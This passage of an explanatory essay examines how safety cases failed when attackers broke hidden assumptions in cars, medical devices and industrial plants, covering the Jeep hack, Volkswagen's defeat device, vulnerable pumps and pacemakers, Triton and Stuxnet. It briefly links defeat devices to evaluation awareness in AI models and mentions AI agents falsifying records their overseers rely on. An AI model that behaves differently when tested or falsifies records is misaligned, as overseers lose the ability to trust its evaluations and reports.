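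*Wired* magazine reported the demonstration on 21 July 2015, and within days Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles. The updated version of the company's filing with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, lists 1,416,903 (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 15V-461*, 2017). Valasek and Miller estimated that hundreds of thousands of vehicles were vulnerable. Fiat Chrysler wrote that it had not determined that a defect existed and was acting to protect its customers.

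The filing also states that exploiting the flaws had required "physical access to a subject vehicle", expertise and a long time. This seems to contradict Valasek and Miller, who attacked the car from a distance. The two accounts can both be true if the company meant that an attacker needs a car to practise on. But the attacker can buy that car, so the requirement doesn't protect the owners of other cars. Miller recalls that he could have compromised any of the 1.4 million cars from his living room, as long as the car was on.

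When NHTSA opened an inquiry into the recall, it had counted no complaints, crashes, injuries or deaths. The only entry above zero was under "other", for the demonstration itself. A safety engineer who looked only at accident records would have found no evidence of the flaw. Even if there had been earlier attacks, those records might not have shown them. Miller writes that he and Valasek attacked the Jeep hundreds of times and reprogrammed its control units dozens of times, and that the car never alerted Chrysler. The attacks left almost no forensic evidence.

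Owners had to install the first software fix themselves or visit a dealer. According to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017), Fiat Chrysler had remedied about 75% of the vehicles by its April 2016 report and nearly 99% by July 2017. The mobile phone carrier had closed the long-range route for all of them in July 2015. Otherwise, hundreds of thousands of cars would have stayed open to a published attack for months.

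### Volkswagen's defeat device

In all of these cases, the evidence about the car was at least honest, which was not true when regulators checked Volkswagen's claims about pollution from its diesel cars. The test took place in a laboratory, where a car drives on rollers through a fixed and published sequence of speeds. Anyone who relied on the result assumed that the car would control its emissions the same way on the road.

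In *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014), Thompson, Carder and colleagues at West Virginia University tested three diesel cars outside the laboratory, driving each over five routes in California with portable measuring equipment on board. They were interested mainly in nitrogen oxides, which harm health and which the US limited to about 0.043 grams per kilometre. California's regulator also tested two of the cars on rollers.

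| Car | In the laboratory | On the road |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.022 g/km, about half the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| B | 0.016 g/km, just over a third of the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| C | Not tested | At or below the limit, except about 10 times it on a hilly route |

Per kilometre, car A emitted roughly 30 to 70 times as much on the road as in the laboratory. The obvious innocent explanations did not fit. None of the cars showed a fault code, and all had fairly low mileage. The road tests began with warm engines, which normally pollute less than cold ones. Car C's results also suggested that a diesel car could stay within the limit on most ordinary roads. The researchers accused no one and limited their conclusions to the three cars, which they did not name. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) later confirmed that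 the two worst were Volkswagens. The project was also cheap, with funding of about $69,000 (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016).

Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that detected when a car was being tested. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency, quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, the software used steering wheel position, speed, how long the engine had been running, and air pressure. When these matched the official procedure, the car ran its pollution controls in full. Otherwise it cut them back, and emissions rose to as much as 40 times the limit. The US Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* dates the plan to around 2006, when the engineers realised they could not build a diesel engine that met new emissions limits and would also sell well enough. Volkswagen sold about 590,000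 such cars in the United States.

Volkswagen then spent more than 18 months giving regulators innocent technical explanations for the difference between emissions on the road and in the laboratory. In safety-case terms, the West Virginia team had raised a defeater, and regulators depended heavily on the manufacturer to investigate it. Prosecutors said Volkswagen also used a software update to make the cars better at recognising a test, while telling regulators that the update was meant to improve durability and emissions. In January 2017, the company agreed to plead guilty and pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties, on top of earlier settlements worth more than $15 billion.

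More laboratory tests would not have exposed the deception. The 3/n rule from the previous section assumes that the tests resemble real use, but the software made the cars behave differently when they were tested. Three thousand clean runs on the rollers would have shown very precisely how the cars behaved on rollers, but not how they behaved on the road. The deception failed when somebody measured the cars under conditions that the software did not recognise as a test.

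Cheating on a safety test could also go unnoticed for years if the test covers protection against rare events, because that protection may go years without being needed. Cheating on a brake test would be harder to hide than cheating on an emissions test, since crashes would eventually expose a car that braked properly only in the laboratory, whereas drivers can't see nitrogen oxides. Any product that can detect when it is being tested can pass without being safe, whether its maker arranged this or, as researchers fear with evaluation awareness in AI models, it happened without anyone intending it.

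A week after accusing Volkswagen in September 2015, the EPA announced that it would add screening for defeat devices to its checks (*Learn About Volkswagen Violations*). The 2017 settlement required Volkswagen to test its cars on the road with the same type of portable equipment that had revealed its cheating.

### From random faults to attacker effort

Rules for car electronics also had to change. The main safety standard, ISO 26262, first appeared in 2011 and covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electronics. Engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could hurt people, how often the car is in a situation where it matters, and how well a driver could cope. These ratings determine how strict the development process must be, from level A up to level D.

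The second rating relies on the assumption that faults occur at random times, which an attacker can make false. A fault that could kill and that most drivers could not control gets level D, the strictest, if it is dangerous in situations that make up more than 10% of driving time. If those situations make up less than 1%, it may get only level B. The lower level makes sense for a random fault, which will probably occur at a harmless moment. But Checkoway and colleagues noted that malicious software could wait for a particular speed, place or time of day. If an attacker can wait for the dangerous situation, its rarity does not justify lowering the level from D to B.

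The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 added guidance on coordinating safety work with cybersecurity, but left the security analysis itself to another standard, ISO/SAE 21434, which came out in 2021. The newer standard is meant to help engineers keep up with current technology and "evolving attack methods" (ISO, 2021). It rates how feasible an attack is instead of how probable a fault is. Attackers "don't roll dice", as the software vendor itemis' guide *Attack Feasibility* puts it, but choose the easiest path.

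*Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023) sets out the four ratings for attack feasibility: high, medium, low and very low. The more effort an attack takes, the lower its rating. In the most detailed of the standard's three approaches, analysts consider five factors: the time needed, the attacker's expertise, knowledge of the target, the window of opportunity, and equipment. The resulting rating is close to the measure Littlewood and colleagues wanted in 1993, but it is a rough category instead of a probability.

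The result depends a great deal on whose effort the analyst counts. The standard's guidance includes an example points scale, on which 25 or more points means very low feasibility and 13 or fewer means high. More than six months' work scores 19 and expert skill scores 6. As a rough illustration, the Jeep attack scores:

19 (time) + 6 (expertise) + 0 (knowledge) + 0 (opportunity) + 0 (equipment) = 25

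That assumes public information, unlimited access and ordinary equipment. An analyst could therefore have rated an attack "very low" before two people carried it out. If an expert then builds the attack into a device and sells it, the buyer needs less than a day (0 points), no expertise (0) and one specialised piece of equipment (4). The total is 4, so the rating rises to "high" even though the car has not changed. A safety case that relies on the first rating therefore depends on nobody sharing the work.

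In *CAN Injection* (2023), the engineer Ken Tindell described how thieves were stealing keyless cars with ready-made devices that sent a false message on the car's internal network, indicating that a valid key was present. The thieves needed physical access to the car, which may be a poor way to sabotage its brakes but is a good way to steal it. Another of the standard's three approaches considers only how close the attacker has to get, and its example scale gives attacks that need physical contact the lowest feasibility rating. An analyst who used that scale alone would have ranked these thefts among the least feasible attacks.

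### What UN Regulation 155 requires

ISO/SAE 21434 is voluntary, but UN Regulation 155 is legally binding in the countries that apply it. Before regulators approve a type of vehicle for sale, the manufacturer must run a certified cybersecurity management system and show that the vehicle type is protected. According to *UN R155 compliance*, a guide from the car security company VicOne, the rule has covered all new vehicles in the European Union since July 2024 and new vehicle types in Great Britain since June 2026. The United States does not take part in this approval system.

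The regulation contradicts the old assumption that messages inside the car can be trusted. VicOne's *What is UN R155?* counts 69 attack routes or risks that manufacturers must consider, including forged messages inside the car. In 2023 the countries that apply the regulation voted 35 to none to adopt clearer explanations and examples of forgery, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2023). Manufacturers must also detect and respond to attacks throughout a vehicle's life, which should help with Miller's complaint that his Jeep never raised an alarm. This duty to keep watching may matter more than the list, because the list can't include risks that nobody has thought of.

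Older cars will be on the road for many years, and some still depend on the assumptions that failed in 2010. At Black Hat Asia in April 2025, researchers from the security firm PCAutomotive showed that they could remotely take over a 2020 Nissan Leaf and turn its steering wheel while it was moving. The design again relied on the assumption that any steering command on the internal network came from a part of the car entitled to send it. Nissan was still selling a car with this kind of weakness five years after the Jeep recall. The Leaf was built before the new rules applied, so the demonstration doesn't show whether those rules work.

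Rules can introduce new assumptions. In May 2026 regulators were considering a proposal to exempt some ordinary household and business equipment from further assessment when it connects to a vehicle only for power. GlobalAutoRegs lists the proposal as under informal review. The equipment would have to be unmodified and meet local cybersecurity requirements. An attacker would obviously try to modify it, but because the conditions are written down, a reviewer can at least ask how anyone would know that the equipment is unmodified.

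## Medical devices: commands assumed to come from authorised users

Many medical devices, like the cars in the previous section, obeyed any correctly formatted command without checking who had sent it. Their designers assumed that only a doctor, a nurse or the patient could send one. This section starts with infusion pumps, which feed drugs into a patient, because a regulator asked manufacturers to write safety cases for them.

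### The accidents behind the FDA's request

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, received about 56,000 reports of adverse events involving infusion pumps from 2005 through 2009. Manufacturers carried out 87 recalls in the same period, 14 of them in the most serious class, according to the FDA's *White Paper* (2010). The reports included more than 500 deaths, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *FDA Launches Initiative to Reduce Infusion Pump Risks* (2010). A report doesn't prove that the pump caused the death, and US healthcare facilities had over two million pumps. But the FDA concluded that many of the problems came from poor design.

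In one case, a fault called key bounce sometimes made a pump register one press of the zero key as two, so a nurse who typed 10 could have set the pump to 100. The FDA also warned of screens that didn't make clear whether to enter a patient's weight in pounds or kilograms. Confusing the two units changes a weight-based dose by a factor of about 2.2.

In April 2010 the FDA published draft guidance that asked manufacturers to submit a safety case (a "safety assurance case" in the FDA's terms) for new and modified infusion pumps. That August, Medtech Insight's *Early Infusion Pump "Assurance" Cases Inadequate, CDRH Branch Chief Says* (2010) reported that the FDA considered the early ones not very successful. The agency then studied 30 submissions received up to August 2012. The FDA's *Infusion Pump Improvement Initiative* reports that manufacturers took longer to answer the agency's questions,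 but that the agency cleared more pumps and manufacturers withdrew fewer applications. These results are about the approval process and don't show whether the pumps became safer.

The FDA issued the final guidance in December 2014. It recommends, but does not require, a safety case that deals with the causes of four hazards: errors in delivering the drug, the wrong drug, contamination, and injuries such as burns or electric shocks.

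### A safety case for an imaginary pump

Real pump safety cases are hard to find because they contain proprietary information. Weinstock and Goodenough (2009), in *Towards an Assurance Case Practice for Medical Devices*, avoided the problem by writing part of a safety case for an imaginary pump, with help from FDA staff.

They recommend starting the argument from hazards instead of requirements. Suppose a manufacturer's tests show that the low-battery alarm always sounds at least 10 minutes before the battery runs out. Even if the tests are flawless, the argument still assumes that a nurse will hear the alarm and can reach the pump within 10 minutes. An author who starts from the hazard that the patient stops receiving the drug is more likely to notice these assumptions and write them down.

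The finished part of Weinstock and Goodenough's safety case thoroughly covers mistakes in programming the pump. It includes claims that the keypad layout guards against one finger pressing two keys, and that problems from key bounce are rare or absent. But it doesn't cover who is entering the commands. They don't describe their pump as having a network connection, so they had little reason to consider this. Here is what would happen to three of their claims if a stranger could send the pump commands from another room.

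| Claim | Support for it | Effect of a stranger's command |
|---|---|---|
| The settings are the ones intended by the person entering them | Barcode readers, keypad design and tests | The claim is still true, because the stranger intended the settings |
| The settings match the prescription | A caregiver checks the entry, and in some wards a second caregiver does too | The stranger can change the settings after the check |
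| Experience shows that entry errors are rare | A log of errors, reviewed at least monthly | The log says nothing about deliberate changes |

The FDA's 2014 guidance covers attackers, listing "intentional and unintentional security breaches" among the sources of hazards. In it, the FDA asks manufacturers of networked pumps to argue that the connection won't lead to a hazard, and recommends showing that the pump identifies and authenticates users before giving them access.

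The guidance's example hazard tables are less careful. The only causes listed for "corrupted infusion commands" are a fault in storing or retrieving data and a communication problem. The tamperers they mention are patients who adjust their own dose, children, pets and vermin. The FDA tells manufacturers to look for further hazards, but a manufacturer that only worked through the tables could produce a safety case that omits remote attackers.

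### The Hospira Symbiq warning

The Symbiq was a hospital infusion pump made by Hospira. Billy Rios, an independent security researcher, found that an intruder on a hospital's network could take control of the pump, and Hospira confirmed it. The design had assumed that commands from the network came from authorised users. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, judged in *Hospira Symbiq Infusion System Vulnerability* (2015) that an attacker would need only medium skill, but it knew of no publicly available tool for the attack.

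At the end of July 2015, the FDA advised hospitals using Symbiq pumps to "discontinue use of these pumps" and switch to others (quoted in Thibault, 2015, *Medical Device Makers Have No More Cybersecurity Excuses*). The American Hospital Association (2015) passed on the warning and added that the FDA knew of no adverse events and no unauthorised access to a Symbiq in a healthcare setting.

The advice would have been more disruptive for a newer product. Hospira had announced in 2013 that it would retire the Symbiq, for reasons unrelated to security. But hospitals still had the pumps, and other companies still sold them, according to the Lincoln Daily News.

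Hospitals that couldn't replace their pumps immediately could disconnect them from the network, but the network delivered updates to the pumps' drug library, the list of dose limits they use to warn staff about a dangerous setting. Staff would then have to update every pump by hand, which CISA described as labour-intensive and "prone to entry error". Disconnecting the pumps therefore guarded against an attack that might never happen, but it risked more of the mistakes that had led the FDA to ask for safety cases.

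No assurance case for the Symbiq appears to be public, so outsiders can't tell whether Hospira wrote one or what it assumed about the network. The weakness would have invalidated any safety case that assumed network commands were genuine, but the warning is not an example of an attacker defeating a known safety case.

### Radio contact with a defibrillator

An infusion pump usually stays in a building with staff and locked doors, but an implanted defibrillator goes everywhere with the patient. It monitors the heart and gives a shock if it detects a dangerous rhythm. Doctors adjust it by radio, using a machine called a programmer that they hold close to the patient's chest. The design relied on the assumption that anyone in radio contact with it was a clinician with a programmer.

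Halperin, Heydt-Benjamin and colleagues (2008) tested this assumption in *Pacemakers and Implantable Cardiac Defibrillators*. They used a general-purpose radio controlled by a computer to study the signals of a defibrillator that Medtronic had introduced in 2003. The defibrillator sent the patient's name and medical details without encryption. Using only their own radio equipment, the researchers could also change its settings, switch off its treatments and make it deliver a type of shock meant for hospital tests.

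They did all this with one model in a laboratory, with no patient attached and the radio a few centimetres away. They did not establish how far away an attacker could be, but they pointed out that newer implants used longer-range radio, so the need to get close was already becoming a weaker safeguard.

Schneier's *Hacking Medical Devices* quotes the researchers as saying that "the risk to patients is low" and that nothing in their report should deter anyone from having a defibrillator that a doctor recommends. They knew of no case in which a malicious attack had harmed a patient with an implant.

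### Keeping attackers out and letting doctors in

A secret key would stop strangers from sending commands to the defibrillator, but it could also stop a doctor. A patient may collapse far from home and arrive unconscious at a hospital that has never seen them. If only the patient's own clinic has the key, the emergency team can't adjust the device.

Even a very reliable lock could do harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 500,000 people have an implant, that 1% of them a year need an unfamiliar hospital to adjust it urgently, and that the lock keeps the doctors out one time in a thousand. The lock would then block urgent care for 500,000 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 5 patients a year. An attacker would have to be fairly active to do as much damage.

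Giving every hospital the same key would solve the emergency problem, but thousands of device programmers would then contain the key, and an attacker would need to obtain only one. The patient could instead carry the key on a card or bracelet, but might leave it at home.

Halperin and colleagues also built prototypes of other defences, which drew their power from the incoming radio signal so that an attacker couldn't use them to drain the implant's battery. One made a sound when somebody tried to communicate with the implant. The researchers tested whether a patient would hear it by burying it in bacon and ground beef as a stand-in for a human chest. An alarm like this can't lock out a doctor, but it also doesn't stop an attacker, and it is little use to a patient who is asleep. Another prototype sent a key as a vibration that a receiver could pick up by touching the patient's skin, which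 an emergency team can easily do but a stranger across the room can't. This design again relies on the assumption that anyone close to the patient is entitled to be there, though here the researchers made that assumption deliberately.

In *They Can Hear Your Heartbeats*, Gollakota, Hassanieh and colleagues (2011) designed a wearable "shield" that controls access to the implant from outside the body by jamming unauthorised commands. Emergency staff who need access can take it off. The shield works with existing implants, so patients don't need surgery to use it. A sufficiently powerful transmitter nearby could still get through, although the shield would raise an alarm.

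In its general cybersecurity guidance of 2014, the FDA told manufacturers that security controls should not unreasonably hinder access to a device intended for use in emergencies. A safety case for an implant therefore needs evidence both that a stranger can't give it commands and that, in an emergency, a doctor who has never met the patient can. Evidence for one claim is often evidence against the other, so it would be misleading to split them between a security report and a safety report reviewed by different people.

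### The risk of the update itself

In August 2017 the FDA approved a security update for pacemakers that Abbott had acquired when it bought St. Jude Medical. *Abbott Recalls 465,000 Pacemakers for Cybersecurity Patch* (Mezher, 2017) lists six affected models. A nearby attacker with the right equipment could have changed a pacemaker's settings or run down its battery. After the update, a pacemaker would communicate only with equipment that had proved it was authorised.

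The security company MedSec had found the weaknesses, and in 2016 it took its research on St. Jude's devices to Muddy Waters, an investment firm that stood to profit if St. Jude's share price fell. St. Jude denied the allegations and sued both firms. MedSec's motives were a reason to check its work, but they did not affect whether the pacemakers were vulnerable. Abbott, which bought St. Jude, later issued a fix. CISA's *Abbott Laboratories' Accent/Anthem, Accent MRI, Assurity/Allure, and Assurity MRI Pacemaker Vulnerabilities* (2017) notes that another security firm verified that the fix worked.

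The update didn't require removing the pacemaker, but patients had to visit a clinic for it. It took about three minutes, according to Mathias (2017), and the pacemaker ran in a basic backup mode during that time.

BioSpace's *FDA Recalls 465,000 St. Jude Medical Pacemakers Over Hacking Fears* (2017) reprinted the FDA's announcement, which the agency addressed to patients and caregivers as well as doctors. The agency gave failure rates from St. Jude's earlier updates. The last column below applies those rates to all 465,000 pacemakers.

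| What could go wrong | Earlier rate | Expected number |
|---|---|---|
| The update doesn't finish and the old software reloads | 0.161% | About 750 |
| The pacemaker loses its settings | 0.023% | About 110 |
| The pacemaker stops working completely | 0.003% | About 14 |

If the update disabled fourteen pacemakers, the patients would not necessarily die, because medical staff would be present. For patients who depend on their pacemaker for every heartbeat, the FDA suggested considering doing the update at a facility that could provide temporary pacing and replace the device. Still, the update itself would cause these failures, while HCPLive's *Abbott Issues Software Update Amid Risk of Pacemaker Hacking* reported that the FDA knew of no patient whom an attack had harmed.

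On these figures, and counting only complete failures, the update is worthwhile if it prevents equally serious attacks on more than about 3 in every 100,000 patients over the remaining life of their pacemakers. Nobody had the data to say whether the true risk was higher or lower. An attacker had to be near each victim, so an attack on thousands of patients at once was unlikely. But the average risk is irrelevant for a patient with a determined enemy, and for that patient the update is clearly a good idea. The FDA told patients to discuss the update with their doctor at their next regular visit, which seems about right for a real risk with no recorded harm.

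### Insulin pumps that Medtronic couldn't fix

Some devices can't be fixed with a software update. In June 2019 the FDA warned that somebody near a patient could connect by radio to certain older Medtronic insulin pumps, the MiniMed 508 and the MiniMed Paradigm series, and change their settings. These pumps took wireless commands from accessories such as a remote control, and their safety depended on those commands coming from the patient's own accessories. Too much insulin can cause dangerously low blood sugar, and too little can lead to a life-threatening build-up of acids in the blood.

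Medtronic could not adequately secure the pumps with a software update, so it recalled them and offered patients newer models. It had identified about 4,000 people in the United States who might be using the recalled pumps. The FDA knew of no confirmed reports of harm from the weakness. According to *Wired*'s *These Hackers Made an App That Kills to Prove a Point* (2019), Rios and his colleague Jonathan Butts had built a demonstration phone app that could control the pumps, because they thought Medtronic and regulators were moving too slowly. Nobody used the app on a patient.

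*People Are Clamoring to Buy Old Insulin Pumps* (*The Atlantic*, 2019) described people with diabetes who sought out old Medtronic pumps because of the same weakness. It let them connect the pump to a glucose sensor and home-made software, which adjusted their insulin automatically through the night. Like an attacker's software, theirs came from outside the manufacturer's approved system. A safety case for such a pump has to say who counts as authorised, and not all patients accepted that the manufacturer should decide.

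### The Contec patient monitors

In January 2025 the FDA and CISA warned hospitals about the Contec CMS8000, a bedside monitor that displays vital signs such as heart rate and blood oxygen. Epsimed sold the same monitor under the name MN-120. An outsider might be able to take control of the monitor. Once connected to the internet, it also sent patients' data outside the hospital. The FDA knew of no related injuries, deaths or security incidents, and didn't say how many of the monitors were in use.

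CISA found that the monitor's own software contacted a fixed internet address belonging to a university and could accept and run files from it. CISA called this a backdoor. Researchers at the security company Claroty argued that it was more likely an insecure design than a deliberate trap, partly because Contec's manual told hospitals to use that address for their own central monitoring system. Claroty's explanation seems plausible, but hospitals are at risk either way. The monitor would accept files from whoever controlled the address, and a false reading could lead doctors to give the wrong treatment.

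The FDA had authorised the monitors only for wired connections, but it knew that some on the market also had wireless ones. Anyone who relied on the FDA's review was assuming that the monitor on the ward was the same version the agency had assessed.

No software fix was available when the warning came out. The FDA advised hospitals that needed remote monitoring to stop using the device. Others could keep using it as a local display if they unplugged its network cable and disabled any wireless connection.

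### How much the absence of recorded harm shows

The FDA knew of no patient hurt by an attack in any of the four cases it warned about. Hundreds of deaths had led to its first request for safety cases, and nobody suggested that attackers had caused them. A hospital with a limited budget would therefore have been right to worry more about key bounce than about hackers.

As with the Jeep, though, the records might not have shown an attack. According to the FDA's 2014 guidance, manufacturers reported the cause of some pump problems as "unknown", and later analysis traced many of these to the pump's design. Manufacturers could also have missed an intruder, but this is not evidence that any attacks took place. Weinstock and Goodenough list a related way a safety case can go wrong, which is treating a hazard's past rarity as direct evidence that it is under control.

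### Section 524B and the FDA's current guidance

For years the FDA relied mainly on guidance to get manufacturers to address security. In December 2022, Congress added section 524B to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, and the section took effect in March 2023. It applies to "cyber devices", meaning devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and have features that an attacker might exploit.

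To sell such a device, a manufacturer must give the FDA a plan for finding and dealing with weaknesses after the device goes on sale. Its processes must provide "reasonable assurance" that the device and related systems are secure. It must release updates for critical weaknesses as soon as possible and for less urgent ones on a regular schedule. It must also list the device's software components, including those from other companies. This list should help with the problem that car makers had with suppliers' code, at least when someone finds a flaw in a component that the list names.

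The FDA revised its guidance, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices*, in June 2025 to cover the new law. Under the guidance, a USB port or short-range radio can be enough for a device to count as able to connect to the internet, so a new defibrillator like the one Halperin and colleagues tested would probably qualify.

The guidance also tells manufacturers to assess how easily somebody could exploit a weakness, rather than estimate the likelihood of an attack from historical data. It asks them to state their assumptions about the device's operating environment. It recommends treating hospital networks as hostile and assuming that an adversary can alter, block or repeat messages on them. A device designed according to this advice could not have relied on the network as the Symbiq did.

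Section 524B does not apply to devices that manufacturers submitted to the FDA before it took effect, unless a later change requires a new submission. Hospitals keep equipment for many years, so older devices will remain on their networks. For new devices, the law should mean more frequent security updates. Each update to an implant has a small chance of failure, so manufacturers will have to weigh that risk against the risk of an attack every time, as in the pacemaker case, usually without knowing how likely an attack is.

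## Industrial plants: safety systems assumed independent and readings assumed true

An infusion pump may have nothing to stop a false command from causing the wrong dose, but a refinery or chemical plant usually has a second computer system whose only job is to shut the process down when something goes wrong. Safety arguments for these plants rely heavily on the control system and the shutdown system failing independently. They also assume that the temperatures, pressures and speeds reported to the operators and the shutdown system are real, and attackers have broken both assumptions.

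### Two systems for one process

The safety system does nothing until a reading, such as a furnace's temperature, crosses a limit. It then cuts off the fuel, whatever the ordinary control system is doing. *TRISIS Malware* (2017), a report by the industrial security company Dragos, explains that safety controllers are usually connected to the machinery so that the control system cannot carry on.

International standards grade each safety function by its safety integrity level, from 1 to 4. At level 3, a function that the plant rarely needs must fail less than one time in 1,000 when called on. Schneider Electric's Triconex controllers, which certifiers approve for use up to level 3, achieve this partly by having three processors that run the same program and vote on every output. If one disagrees with the other two, the controller takes it out of service. Suppose each processor independently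 has a probability p of giving the wrong answer. The chance that at least two are wrong together is:

3p²(1 − p) + p³ ≈ 3p²

With p = 0.001, that is about three in a million. But if someone loads the same wrong program into all three processors, their votes will agree.

Analysts multiply the failure probabilities of the control system and the safety system because the two use separate equipment and programs. According to Dragos, however, plants often connect the two more closely than they should, and sometimes more closely than the operators realise.

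| Connection between the two systems | Effect on running the plant | What an intruder on the control network can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Shared network | Cheaper wiring and support, and sensor data can flow both ways | The safety controllers, including the service that reprograms them |
| Firewall that lets the control system only read safety data | Operators still see the data, but engineers must go to the safety workstation to change a program | The safety controllers, if the firewall has a flaw |
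| Completely separate networks | The control system can't use the safety sensors' data | Nothing on the safety network |

A safety argument that counts two independent layers is making a claim about which row the plant is in.

### The Triton attack

Petro Rabigh, a large refinery and chemical complex on Saudi Arabia's Red Sea coast, relied on Triconex controllers to shut equipment down before a dangerous condition caused an accident. The worst accidents there could include explosions and the release of toxic hydrogen sulphide, according to an investigator quoted by E&E News, an energy news service.

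The attackers had entered the company's office network by May 2017, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Case Study* (2022). From there they reached the plant's networks and then the safety controllers, where they installed the malware known as Triton or Trisis.

Two conditions had left the controllers exposed. The plant had connected its safety system to the operations network, against recommended practice, according to Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure*. Staff at Petro Rabigh had also left the controllers' physical key switch on "program" while the plant was operating. When the switch is set to "run", nobody can change the controller's program. The malware could not have delivered its payload unless the switch was on "program", according to ICS-CERT's *Schneider Electric Triconex Tricon (Update B)*, a US government advisory.

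Schneider Electric's standard instructions covered both conditions. They told customers to isolate the safety network, never to leave a controller in program mode, and to set up an alarm to alert operators if anyone did. But a plant could cite the controller's certified failure rate in its own safety case without claiming that the key had been turned out of program mode, and the manufacturer's written assumption would then be hidden again. Petro Rabigh has not published its safety case, so the document may have included the key's position and staff may have ignored that requirement. Accident records would not have revealed the problem, because a controller left in program mode is no more likely to break down.

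On 2 June 2017, one of the controllers shut down part of the plant for no obvious reason. Schneider Electric's specialists tested the controller on site, took it back to their laboratory and attributed the shutdown to a mechanical fault. The plant restarted after a week, and the attackers kept their access for another two months.

On the evening of 4 August, six controllers started an emergency shutdown. The engineers in the control room saw nothing unusual on their screens or in the plant. This time investigators found the malware. CyberScoop's *Trisis investigator says Saudi plant outage could have been prevented* (2019) reported that one of them, Julian Gutmanis, later called the June investigation "insufficient". That seems fair, though a safety controller that trips for no apparent reason often just has a faulty part. The specialists were looking for the kind of failure that everyone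 expected based on the safety argument.

The attackers apparently shut the plant down by mistake. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) attributes the shutdown to bugs in the malware, which led several controllers to detect an anomaly and put the plant into a safe state. According to Idaho National Laboratory, a check that compared the program code on the redundant processors had failed. The check was a precaution against accidental faults, and it caught the attack only because the malware had bugs.

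The August outage lasted ten days, but nobody was hurt and nothing was physically damaged. Idaho National Laboratory estimates the lost revenue at about $938,000. That looks much too low, even if only part of the complex stopped, because the company sells more than $9 billion of products a year, or roughly $250 million every ten days.

In June 2018, Schneider Electric released a version of the controller without the weakness. Nearly four years later, the FBI warned that older versions were still in use and that someone could design a similar attack on other makers' safety systems.

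### What the Triton attackers wanted

FireEye, the security firm Petro Rabigh hired, judged with "moderate confidence" that the attackers were developing the ability to cause physical damage and had shut the plant down inadvertently (Security Affairs quotes the analysis). The US Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* summarises an indictment alleging that an employee of a Russian defence ministry research institute and others designed Triton to make the safety system unsafe while it appeared to work normally. No court has tested this allegation.

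Dragos suggested in 2017 that attackers might only want to stop production. This would be much easier than causing an explosion, which requires both detailed knowledge of the plant and a part of the plant that lacks mechanical protection. What the attackers did after the June shutdown counts against this explanation. The shutdown had already stopped production, but they stayed quiet and kept working on the controllers for two more months.

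Their longer-term plan is less clear. They may have intended to cause an accident, to keep the option open in case of a conflict, or to practise for another target. E&E News reported that several sources and security firms did not know the final goal. Dragos did not have the files containing the replacement safety program, so it couldn't tell which limits the attackers meant to change. The Department of Justice also alleges that the group researched similar refineries in the United States in 2018 and tried unsuccessfully to break into their owner's computers.

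According to the FBI, Triton gave the attackers complete remote control of the safety system. A safety argument could therefore no longer rely on the figure of one failure in 1,000, whatever the attackers planned to do.

### Stuxnet and the false readings

A safety system in perfect working order can still fail to act if its readings are wrong, and this also happens by accident. The US Chemical Safety Board found that before the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 people, a faulty instrument showed the liquid level in a tower slowly falling while the tower was overfilling. Engineers guard against such faults by fitting several sensors and comparing their readings, which works well as long as nobody can change all the readings together.

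Stuxnet, malware that security researchers discovered in 2010, targeted the Iranian uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, where thousands of centrifuges spun uranium gas at high speed. It is widely attributed to the United States and Israel. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013), by the control-system security analyst Ralph Langner, describes how an early version took over the system that protected the centrifuges from dangerous pressure. The malware recorded 21 seconds of normal readings, then replayed them in a loop while the real pressure rose.

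The hidden assumption was that the readings came from the machinery. When the attack replaced them with a recording, the operators' screens looked normal. The original protection program kept running, but it was also responding to the recording, and its commands no longer had any effect. Another operator or program relying on the same readings would not have helped. A later version of the attack changed the centrifuges' speed instead.

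Estimates of the damage vary a great deal:

| Source | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, then Iran's president (2010) | Problems with "a limited number" of centrifuges |
| Albright, Brannan and Walrond, Institute for Science and International Security (2010) | Possibly about 1,000 centrifuges, out of roughly 9,000 installed |
| Kim Zetter, in *Wired* (2011) | Between 1,000 and 2,000 centrifuges replaced within a few months |
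| Ivanka Barzashka, in the *RUSI Journal* (2013) | Evidence of damage circumstantial, with no lasting harm to Iran's enrichment capacity |

These estimates don't all measure the same thing. International inspectors could see Iran replacing centrifuges, but not why each one had failed. The centrifuges were already unreliable, and Zetter wrote that Iran would normally have replaced about 800 a year. A figure of around 1,000 is plausible, but some of those centrifuges would have failed without the attack. Barzashka instead asked whether Iran ended up with less enriched uranium. Langner argued that the attackers kept the damage low so that Iran's engineers would keep looking for ordinary faults. If so, the damage is hard to estimate partly because of how the attack was designed.

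An attacker who controlled both of a plant's computer systems could combine the two failures. Control Engineering's *Advice from the Triton cybersecurity incident* explains that the plant could then become unsafe without the staff or the safety system detecting it. The article adds that Idaho National Laboratory had demonstrated false readings of this kind at least ten years earlier.

One remedy is a measurement that doesn't pass through the computers, such as a mechanical pressure gauge that someone reads in person. A relief valve is better still, since it responds to the pressure itself. A later section covers the same problem with AI agents that falsify the records their overseers rely on.

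### The attacks on Polish energy sites in December 2025

On 29 December 2025, during snowstorms and low temperatures, an attacker tried to destroy equipment and data at energy sites across Poland. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) by CERT Polska, the country's national incident response team, compares the attacks to arson. SecurityWeek reports that the team's head told the Associated Press he knew of no other destructive cyberattack on the energy sector in a NATO or EU country.

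| Target | Assumption that failed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| At least 30 wind and solar farms | Only authorised people could log in to the devices that link the farm to the grid | Grid operators lost remote contact with the farms, which kept generating |
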